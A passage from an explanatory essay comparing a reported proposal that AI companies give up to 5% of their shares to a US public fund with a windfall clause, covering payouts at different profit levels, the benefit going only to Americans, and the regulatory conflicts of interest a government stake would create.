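The idea became more specific over the summer. The Financial Times reported that Sam Altman had suggested leading AI companies each give 5% of their shares to a US fund (summarized in Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* reports that OpenAI had talked with White House officials for more than a year about donating between 1% and 5% of the company. At the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI was seeking in December, 5% would be worth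 about $62 billion, or roughly $180 for each American.

Owning shares would give the public much more than a windfall clause if AI companies were merely very successful. If a company made an annual profit of $1 trillion, a fund with a 5% stake would be entitled to $50 billion, ignoring taxes, compared with $8.8 billion under the clause. The two amounts would be equal at a profit of about $1.5 trillion. At $3 trillion, the fund's share would be $150 billion a year, and the clause would provide $371 billion. To get cash, the fund would have to receive dividends or sell shares, but it would not have to wait for a windfall or sue to collect one.

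However, the reported plan would benefit only Americans, while O'Keefe and colleagues want a windfall clause to help people worldwide. Stan reported in June that there was also no legal mechanism for giving Americans shares in AI companies, though President Trump planned to discuss the idea with the companies and his administration had already taken stakes in Intel and IBM.

A government that owns part of an AI company would also lose money by restricting that company's products. Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI may want a fund partly as insurance against regulation. If the government's 5% stake in a company pays for popular benefits, voters as well as politicians may oppose a rule that lowers its share price. A windfall clause could create a similar conflict, but only once profits were enormous, and the money would go to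 a charity or fund with no power to regulate.
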